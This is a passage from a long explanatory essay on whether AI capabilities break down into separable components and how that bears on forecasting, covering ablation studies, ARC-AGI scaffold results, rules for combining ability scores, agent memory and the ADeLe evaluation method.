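Board games offer an unusually clear test of whether a network has an internal model, because the correct state of the board is always known. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello games. The network never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could work out from its internal activity which squares held which colour of disc.

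The researchers could read the board out of the network, but the network might not have been using it. To test this, they changed the colour of a disc on the internal board while leaving the list of moves alone. The network's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the edited board, even for some positions that could never occur in a real game. This shows that the internal board helps cause the predictions.

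Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a very different result with planets. They trained a network to predict orbits, which it did very accurately. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In the test, researchers adapt the network to a new task using a small amount of data and observe how it generalises. A network that already represented forces should need only a few examples to predict them correctly elsewhere, but this one failed to do so. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they found one that made no physical sense.

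A network can predict a planet's orbit without using forces, because the orbit is an ellipse and the network only has to continue the curve. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who described the shapes of the orbits, and Newton, who explained them. The paper reports that forces did not emerge in a network about the size of GPT-2, even when it was trained on 20 billion tokens (small pieces of data). It connects what such networks learn to their inductive biases, which are tendencies to favor some kinds of pattern over others when several fit the data.

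The two experiments tested for different things. The Othello network keeps a record of the current situation, which is close to what Marcus means by a cognitive model. Vafa and colleagues looked for a law that explains why situations change. Their result is compatible with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, because the theorem covers agents that can achieve many different goals, not networks that only predict. Both studies used small networks trained on a single subject, so neither shows what the largest language models contain.

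### Divisions that emerge during training

If training produces separate mechanisms, they might at least form groups that match the broad headings on a component list. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues took a method that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain and used it to find language-selective units in language models. Disabling these units harmed performance on language tasks. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues argue that the method may have picked out neurons with extreme values, in which case the damage to language would not show that the models have a language network.

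Han and colleagues carried out a larger study that dealt with much of this objection. They used 46 tasks in four domains that involve different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The subjects were six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each neuron, the researchers estimated its importance to a task as

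(value on the original question − value on the altered question) × effect of a small change in the neuron on the answer

A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two questions and affects the model's answer. Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, disabled them and tested the model on all the other tasks.

| Neurons disabled | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
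|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average damage was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Formal reasoning dominates the first figure because it supplied 20 of the tasks, and so about two thirds of the pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19%, still far above the damage to other domains. The results were similar when the researchers used zeros or average values instead of the altered question. Only the social neurons look doubtful as a component, because disabling them did fairly little harm even to other social tasks.

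This is the best evidence so far that large models have a division of functions resembling the human brain's. The researchers chose the four domains in advance, but automatically grouping the tasks by shared neurons produced nearly the same four. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. The GPT-2 result makes it less likely that the groups merely reflect differences in vocabulary between, say, physical and social questions.

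The divisions don't match the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, though. Arithmetic and deduction are under separate headings on their list, but they share many neurons in these models. Their heading for on-the-spot reasoning covers both deduction and understanding what others believe, which depend on largely different neurons. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports on 20 language models in which the units most involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs were ablated. The results suggest that these units also contribute to pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. The first skill could easily be listed under reasoning and the second under language.

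Arithmetic is grouped differently again under another method. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the weights (the parameters that connect parts of the network) that a model uses to recite memorised text from those it uses more generally. Changing a widely used combination of weights increases the model's errors on many texts. Changing a combination used only to recite one passage has little effect on average, so the researchers removed the combinations with little average effect.

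The edited model recited much less of its training data. It often continued a memorised passage with different but sensible words, whereas an earlier method for removing memorised text sometimes left the model repeating the word "measure". The edited model largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied text, but it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a text.

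This method groups arithmetic with memory, while the study by Han and colleagues groups it with logic. Both findings can be true, because a sum may require both a general procedure and memorised number facts. But they make it doubtful that a network has one correct list of components. Which parts look separate depends on what the researcher removes and which tasks they test.

### Modules that engineers designed

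A component that engineers build in deliberately is easier to identify, but they can still be wrong about what it contributes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of June 2025 had two connected modules loosely modelled on the brain: one for slow, abstract planning and one for fast, detailed computation. Its developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, after training on only 1,000 tasks. It had 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model.

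The organisation that runs the benchmark then tested HRM on hidden puzzles. According to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, the model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The first score is impressive for such a small network. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* traces where it came from:

- Replacing the two-part hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference.
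- An outer loop, in which the model repeatedly feeds its answer back in and revises it, contributed a great deal, especially during training.
- Training on other puzzles helped only a little. Most of the performance came from learning the specific tasks that the evaluation used.
- Training on altered copies of each puzzle was essential, but 300 copies were enough, not the 1,000 that the developers had used.

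The ablations suggest that repeated revision explains much more of the original result than hierarchical planning does, though the developers had said relatively little about revision. A forecaster who took the result at face value might have concluded that the developers had built hierarchical planning, which is on Hassabis's list of missing parts.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) supports this conclusion. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), TRM replaced HRM's hierarchy with a single network of 7 million parameters and performed better. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM kept HRM's repeated revision, and in its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize credits refinement loops with a key role in achieving such scores with very small networks.

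TRM's performance also has several sources. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that voting across the model's answers to 1,000 altered versions of a puzzle added 10.75 percentage points over a single attempt. The model also receives a label identifying each puzzle, and accuracy fell to zero when researchers replaced it with a blank or random label. The model evidently relies on what it learned about particular puzzles. But the blank label was also unfamiliar to the model, so part of the drop could come from the same spreading damage that makes zeroing a neuron hard to interpret.

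### Removing parts of the scaffold

Researchers can also remove the scaffold around a model, and this can change the score more than a new version of the model does. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this test with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

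OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

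ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two kinds of setup at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

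Removing the retained reasoning lowers the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort, so more thinking each turn can partly compensate for losing earlier reasoning. In the standard setup, the model with no private reasoning did better than the one with a little, perhaps because it had no hidden reasoning to lose and put more into its visible notes. Either way, an ablation measures a component's value in one configuration, and forecasters can't assume that value will be the same in others.

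The notes also make it harder to say where a component is. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its unfinished plans, in a shorthand it invented for each game. ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic world models. A researcher who searched only the network's weights for a model of the game would miss the part written in the notes.

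ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-3 tests four components: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the standard setup, in large part because that setup lacked two settings that OpenAI already used in its products. Someone who saw only the failure could have blamed any of the four components and waited for a breakthrough. With the two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3%. About two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% on ARC Prize's hidden games in a similar setup, so the model also mattered a great deal.

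Builders of other successful systems have also found it hard to attribute their success to one part. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files. The entry scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder attributes such results to many complementary choices in design and training.

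### Why a mechanism does not give a date

Ablations support the idea that AI systems have separable parts. These parts, such as a unit for plural subjects or attention heads that assign roles to words, tend to be smaller than the listed ingredients, and several ingredients may use the same parts. Identifying them helps explain how a model works, but it is hard to use them to forecast when an ability will arrive.

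Researchers usually look for a mechanism in a model that already has the ability. Llama3-70B was solving 95% of the pattern problems before anyone identified the heads responsible, so nobody could have used that discovery to predict its success. Ablation also reveals little about an ability that every model lacks. If no network can keep learning for months after release, there is no working mechanism to remove, and studying the failure doesn't show how long it will take to invent one.

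An ability can also appear before the mechanism that researchers associate with it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, networks trained on few words and few rules first solved the task with simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. A forecaster who waited for the symbolic mechanism would have predicted success on the task too late. Another who inferred the mechanism from the early success might have overestimated the networks' performance on unfamiliar problems.

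To estimate when models will gain an ability, researchers would have to measure the same mechanism in a series of models, show that it improves at a steady rate, and establish how strong it must be for the ability to appear. Han and colleagues compared GPT-2 with six much larger models and found that the finer divisions accompany better reasoning, but their comparison doesn't show which comes first or how quickly they develop.

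Looking inside a network may be more useful for the other forecasting job, predicting how an existing model will handle a new task. Vafa and colleagues found that models that scored higher on their test for a world model also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on that world model. Two models that predict orbits equally well could score differently on such a test, which would help a forecaster choose between them before trying either on the new task.

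## Does the weakest component limit the whole system?

A forecaster who has measured every component still needs a rule for combining the scores. A system with one very weak component can still reach general intelligence if its strengths can make up for that weakness. But if the weakest component limits the whole system, improving the others helps little until that component improves.

### Four rules for ten scores

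The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, so low scores pull it down more, and a single zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/score, is pulled down even more by low scores. The minimum depends only on the lowest score.

One formula, the generalised mean, contains all four:

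M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p)

Each s is a score, and p determines how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards −∞.

GPT-5 scores 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30% on the ten abilities. The 0% is for long-term memory storage. The table shows the effect of changing only that score.

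| Rule | Storage at 0 | Storage at 10 | Storage at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 58 | 67 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 49 | 61 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 37 | 55 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Adding a small amount of lasting memory raises the overall score by one point under the arithmetic mean and by 49 points under the geometric mean, where perfecting that memory adds only 12 more. Scores under the stricter rules are also harder to extrapolate, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero.

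### The engine analogy

Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose defective parts limit its horsepower, however good the other parts are. They think several parts of current AI are highly defective. They acknowledge that their scoring rule doesn't follow this analogy. It would give a score of 90% to an engine with nine perfect parts and no fuel pump.

The analogy fits some components better than others. Henry Molaison's memory loss left him dependent on care. A deaf person would score close to zero on hearing, another of the ten abilities, but can still live independently and do almost any intellectual work. A rule that treats all ten abilities alike can't be right in both cases, whatever the value of p.

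### A measure that penalises gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets excellence in some abilities hide complete failure in others. Fourati thinks general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", or adequate competence in every essential ability. The proposed measure averages the generalised mean over values of p from −1 to 1. A system with equal scores in every ability gets the same result at every p, while an uneven one scores lower as p falls.

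On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 27% and 58% under the arithmetic mean as Fourati calculates it. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on storage would score about 38% on the same measure.

These figures depend on how the calculation handles zeros. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with one hundredth of full marks would give about 39%, and one trillionth would give about 4%. The test results provide no reason to choose one replacement value over another.

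Fourati also argues that 24% matches GPT-5's results on hard reasoning tests better than 58% does, since versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because the match depends on the test chosen. In Fourati's data, GPT-5.1 scored 1% on one mathematics benchmark and 94% on another.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the list. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, but none for adaptation, a one-point item that tests working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati combined the reasoning items with a weighted geometric mean, the score fell from 70% to 19%. Fourati takes such drops as a sign that even 24% is too high, but they could equally be a reason to doubt the averaging method, because a longer list has more places where a zero can drag down the score.

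The measure works well as a warning about uneven profiles. It is less useful for forecasting because it could barely change for years and then jump. For example, increasing GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 10 would raise its result from 24% to about 48%.

### What happens on tasks that need several abilities

Whether the weakest component limits the whole system is partly an empirical question. In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 prompts for each of seven abilities, such as reasoning and image recognition, and for each of seven pairs of abilities. They tested 17 models, all from 2024 or earlier. In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two abilities in a pair differed by more than three points. In 38 of these, its score on the combined tasks was below both individual scores, and in the other 20 it was between them but closer to the lower one.

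They also changed the models' instructions to improve one ability at a time. For Claude 3 Haiku, instructions that helped with images, its weaker ability, raised the combined score on image reasoning from 49.9 to 54.5. Instructions that helped with reasoning lowered the combined score to 46.4, because they made the model slightly worse at images. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception. Its image score rose by six points, but its reasoning score fell by three and its combined score hardly changed.

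These results are strong evidence against the idea that a strong ability usually makes up for a weak one. They don't fit a strict minimum either, which predicts a combined score equal to the score for the weaker ability, not below it. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty constant, but the combined tasks may still have been harder, which could explain the lower scores.

Another possibility is that the components' success rates multiply. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 constraints, such as a required number of sentences. With few constraints, the models did better than the product of their separate success rates. With 12, they were within about one percentage point of it. At that rate, a model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time would satisfy all 12 about 28% of the time. Raising its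 success rate on one constraint to 100% would increase this only to about 31%, so no single constraint limits the whole system.

Multiplication may even overestimate success on long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, multiplying gives it a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, suggests that success falls faster than this, possibly because agents have trouble detecting and undoing early mistakes. Error recovery would then be what limits the agent, and the list by Hendrycks and colleagues has no heading for it.

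How much a weak component limits the system also depends on the task. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of AI agents in industry, argues that weak components do little harm in simple, tightly defined tasks. For example, an agent that collects data from web pages doesn't need long-term memory. In long, open-ended projects, one missing ability can make the whole project fail.

A system can make up for one weak component and still be limited by another, even on the same benchmark. *DUDA-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents use data to diagnose urban problems. Feedback from running its analyses helped a 27-billion-parameter model make up for weaker basic ability, and with one scaffold it beat the larger Qwen3.8-Max. But performance fell to zero when the researchers removed the specialised tools.

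The four-axis index of AI and human abilities adds the weighted abilities together, so a high score on one axis can offset a low score on another. The researchers also tried a non-compensatory version, which gives each axis its own S-shaped curve and multiplies the results. If a test-taker's curves give 95% for knowledge and 10% for puzzle-solving, the expected score on a benchmark that needs both is 9.5%.

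The multiplicative version did not converge, meaning that the calculation never settled on stable estimates. An intermediate version converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results are weak evidence that strong abilities compensate for weak ones. The data were so sparse that even the additive version needed extra assumptions, and a failed calculation doesn't show that the multiplicative formula is wrong. Benchmark averages would also hide some bottlenecks, because they mix questions that need an ability with questions that don't.

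### Notes and long contexts in place of memory

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for relying on a strength to work around a serious weakness. One example is putting months of documents into a long context window because the model can't form lasting memories. Another is giving a model a search engine because it doesn't recall facts reliably. They argue that such workarounds create a "brittle illusion" of generality and can lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

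The claim that the weakest component limits the whole system can be tested for memory. If long context windows are not enough for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, AI should struggle with such tasks until it has real long-term memory.

AI can now do much longer tasks than it could when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reports that public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a skilled person, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models reached these horizons without the kind of lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

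But METR's tasks are a limited test of memory. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire with little or no background two hours. The results weaken the claim that models can't handle days of work, but they don't show that a model could replace someone who has spent a year in the job.

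Storing notes outside the model is a closer substitute for lasting memory, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes agents that learn from experience by keeping notes and by "dreaming", in which they review past records to correct and reorganise what they have stored. According to a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria on 25 questions about company documents when it had both an organised wiki and search, and 53% with search alone. In other experiments, unverified guesses and outdated notes made later work worse.

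Continual-ARC tests more directly whether agents learn from experience. Agents solve a stream of small puzzles, and each puzzle returns later with new input, so it should help to save the method but not the answer. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses up part of a budget. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports that agents in three scaffolds saved almost none of this budget when they chose what to write down. One agent read its notes almost every time a puzzle returned, but they contained only general advice. When the researchers told them to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the agents saved 17% to 62% of the budget that learning could have saved.

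Finding and updating notes can be as hard as writing them. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a scaffold that had stored the right rule but gave it to the agent on only 40 of 154 returns, because it selected just six notes before receiving each puzzle. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a study in which an agent that only added notes scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

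Some of these failures look fixable without a new kind of memory. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that training models to use a fixed set of notes raised their accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. Engram works on AI memory, so it has an interest in the result, but the improvement on Continual-ARC came from better instructions alone.

The charge of contortion is therefore partly right. Notes are a fragile substitute for memory and can do harm when nobody maintains them, but they replace some of its functions and are getting better. People also rely on notebooks and calendars, so using notes does not by itself show that an ability is fake. None of these experiments followed an agent through months of ordinary work, where Hendrycks and colleagues expect the workaround to fail.

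The storage test behind the score doesn't allow external notes, though a system might use them on the job. Anyone using the score as a forecast therefore has to decide in advance whether they are predicting that a system will pass the test or that it will do the job.

### The effect on dates

Khoja gives a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028. The choice between the three means hardly affects this forecast, because a score that high leaves little room for a weak component. A system with 55% for storage and perfect scores elsewhere would get 95.5% under the arithmetic mean, 94% under the geometric mean and 92% under the harmonic mean. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these dates.

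The rule matters much more when a forecaster estimates each ingredient separately. Suppose general intelligence needs five ingredients, and each has an 80% chance of existing by the end of 2030. If the ingredients are independent, the chance of having all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If either all five will exist by then or none will, the chance is 80%.

To turn these chances into dates, suppose also that nobody has any of the ingredients at the start of 2027, and that each missing one is equally likely to arrive in any year after that. The table gives the chance of success by the end of 2030, then the date when the chance reaches 50%.

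| What general intelligence requires | Independent ingredients | Ingredients that rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33%, early 2032 | 80%, autumn 2028 |
| Any four of the five | 74%, late 2029 | 80%, autumn 2028 |
| All five, plus an unlisted sixth with a 50% chance by 2030 | 16%, late 2033 | 50%, end of 2030 |

The last row shows the effect of an incomplete list. A missing ingredient that is harder than the others lowers both figures, and the forecaster can't correct for it without knowing what it is.

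Real ingredients probably fall between the two columns. The more independent they are, the more it matters whether a system can compensate for a missing one. If the ingredients are independent and a system can do without any single one of the five, the overall chance rises from 33% to 74%. Raising each ingredient's chance from 80% to 90% would increase the overall chance only to 59%. A forecaster might therefore learn more from finding out whether good notes can replace lasting memory than from refining the estimate of when lasting memory will arrive.

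## Predicting how existing models will do on new tasks

A hospital choosing an AI model needs to know which of its tasks the model will get wrong, not what intelligence consists of. On the prediction-first view, a list of abilities is worth using if it helps predict those errors, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to the abilities listed.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested this view in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), using a method named ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They wrote their list of components in advance instead of extracting factors from scores, so a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample.

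### How ADeLe works

The list has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume is how long a competent person would need to answer it, which is similar to METR's time horizon. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, so it is 75% when there are four options.

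The method has five steps:

1. **Rate each question.** GPT-4o reads a rubric for each scale and rates how much of that ability the question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. The levels rise tenfold: at level 3, a sample of 1,000 people would very probably include someone who could answer. A medical question about a 58-year-old man gets 5 for knowledge of applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for spatial reasoning.
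2. **Test the model.** It answers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. **Draw a success curve for each scale.** The curve shows how often the model succeeds at each level. It includes only questions on which no other demand is higher. The medical question therefore counts towards the curve for applied sciences, but not the one for logical reasoning.
4. **Find the ability score.** This is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural sciences.
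5. **Train a predictor.** A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, learns how the 19 ratings relate to the model's successes and failures. For the medical question, it takes the 19 ratings and gives a probability that this particular model will answer correctly.

An ability score is more stable than an average score when the mix of questions changes. Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the questions on its natural-science curve. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would bring that average below 40%, but it wouldn't change the success rate at any level, so the ability score would still be 4.3.

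### How well it predicts

Zhou and colleagues built a separate predictor for each of 15 models and scored each predictor by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

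For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an "accuracy" of about 88%, which seems to be the same figure. But accuracy is a different measure. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

The researchers compared the ratings with two predictors that use the question's text. One represents each word's meaning as a list of numbers and gives the average of these lists to a random forest. The other is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to read a question and predict whether a model will answer it correctly. In the harder tests, the researchers kept whole tasks or benchmarks out of the predictors' training data. The averages below give more weight to models that answered more questions correctly.

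| Test | Model being predicted | ADeLe ratings | Word averages | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar tasks | Average of 15 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| | OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Unseen tasks | Average of 15 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| | OpenAI o1 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Unseen benchmarks | Average of 15 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
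| | GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| | OpenAI o1 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the random forest trained on the ratings ranked questions no better than the trained language model did, but its probabilities were more realistic. They were off by about one percentage point on average, compared with four for the language model. Once the questions were rated, training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

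The ratings had their largest advantage over the other methods on unfamiliar material. Word averages did worse than guessing on unseen benchmarks, perhaps because words associated with success in the training data were associated with failure elsewhere. But for o1, the strongest model in the study, the ratings had almost no advantage over the trained language model on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of hard questions, since o1 got 84% of the questions right.

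These figures may also be higher than a hospital could expect. When the test mixes simple date arithmetic with olympiad mathematics, a predictor can do well by telling easy tasks from hard ones. A hospital would want to know which of its patient records a model will get wrong, and the records may all have similar ratings.

The random forest doesn't use the ability scores, so its success doesn't show that the profile predicts well. The published supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* tests the profile separately. For each scale, it subtracts the demand (d) from the model's ability (a) and turns the difference into a probability, σ(a − d), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's index. It combines these probabilities and the chance of guessing correctly in a generalised mean.

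Suppose a question has demands of 3, 3 and 5, and the model's abilities on those scales are 5, 4 and 3. The probabilities for the three scales are 88%, 73% and 12%. Their arithmetic mean is 58%, and their geometric mean is 42%. The rule that worked best in the study lies between the two and gives 47%. That rule's average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.74 for either of the other means and 0.84 for the random forest. The profile is therefore a useful summary, but it loses some of the information in the ratings and results.

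### How many scales a predictor needs

The ADeLe Team wrote in 2026 that the initial choice of taxonomy is "not that relevant", provided that researchers build predictive models on it and can select the most useful dimensions for each model. The supplement has some evidence on this. It reports the average AUROC for smaller sets of ratings and for other ways of describing a question:

| Ratings used | New questions, familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
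|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader groups | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |

Six ratings predict almost as well as 19. A single rating, GPT-4o's judgment of how difficult the question was, does clearly worse, but on unseen benchmarks it still gives about 80% of the improvement over guessing that all 19 give. Much of what the ratings can predict therefore comes from overall difficulty.

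Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify what an exercise requires, did worse than the single difficulty rating, so the choice of taxonomy can matter a great deal. The team's remark may still hold for reasonable lists of abilities, but Bloom's taxonomy isn't one. A better test would rate the same questions on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, then compare the predictions.

If lists of six, 11 and 19 entries do predict about equally well, their success can't show which list contains the real components of intelligence. The second most useful of the 19 ratings was unguessability, which isn't a part of the mind. The most useful ratings also vary between families of models. Logical reasoning ranked second for Llama models but wasn't in the top ten for DeepSeek's small reasoning models.

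A low ranking doesn't prove that an ability is unimportant. Understanding other minds ranked last, but only about 300 questions depended mainly on it. A theory that claims to identify the real components of intelligence would gain support if its list predicted performance clearly better than other lists of the same length, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Within one field, a single ability scale can work if the description of the task is detailed enough. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted which tasks coding agents would complete on four benchmarks. They gave the language model and its scaffold separate scores and added them:

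chance of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

If the model scores 1.5, the scaffold scores 0.5 and the task scores 1, the agent has a 73% chance of succeeding. With a scaffold that scores −0.5, the chance falls to 50%. These scores can predict how a model will do with a scaffold it has never been tried with, as long as both have been used in other agents.

The researchers estimated a new task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and a reference solution. On all four benchmarks, these estimates predicted success on new tasks better than each agent's average success rate did. The method could save benchmark designers money, because running one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. A company with an unsolved bug has no reference solution, so it would find the full method harder to use.

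### Matching profiles to jobs

Most employers don't have thousands of test questions that represent their work, so *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 410 employees about what their jobs require. The employees worked in six areas, from warehouses to programming. Each chose the five activities that mattered most in their job. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five capabilities the robot would need most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures got the most points for nearly every activity.

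The researchers also profiled six AI systems on 19,535 benchmark questions. Three of the researchers had worked on ADeLe, but this study used a different list of 18 capabilities. The list includes working memory, which ADeLe leaves out because its developers don't find the concept very informative about AI. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the questions, and their ratings for two capabilities differed so much that the researchers dropped those capabilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that demanded one capability often demanded others. These groups partly reflect how people write benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about how the systems work inside.

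All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions and reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of the others at planning actions. The weakest capabilities were also the hardest to separate from the rest statistically, so their scores deserve less confidence.

Prunty and colleagues match a system to an activity by taking a geometric mean of its capability scores, weighted by the employees' points. Suppose the weights for an activity are 60% planning and 40% language. One system scores 4 for planning and 25 for language, and another scores 9 for both. The second system has the higher geometric mean, 9.0 to 8.3. With an arithmetic mean, the first would rank higher, 12.4 to 9.0, so the choice of mean can change which system an employer tries.

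The result compares systems and doesn't give a probability of success, so a system could come top for an activity and still be unable to do it. The researchers checked their method on 20 simulated agents and recovered the shape of their profiles with a correlation of 0.92. But they generated the agents' answers using the same assumptions as the analysis, and they leave it to future work to test whether real tasks fit those assumptions. They recommend using the scores to decide what to pilot.

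### What a profile leaves out

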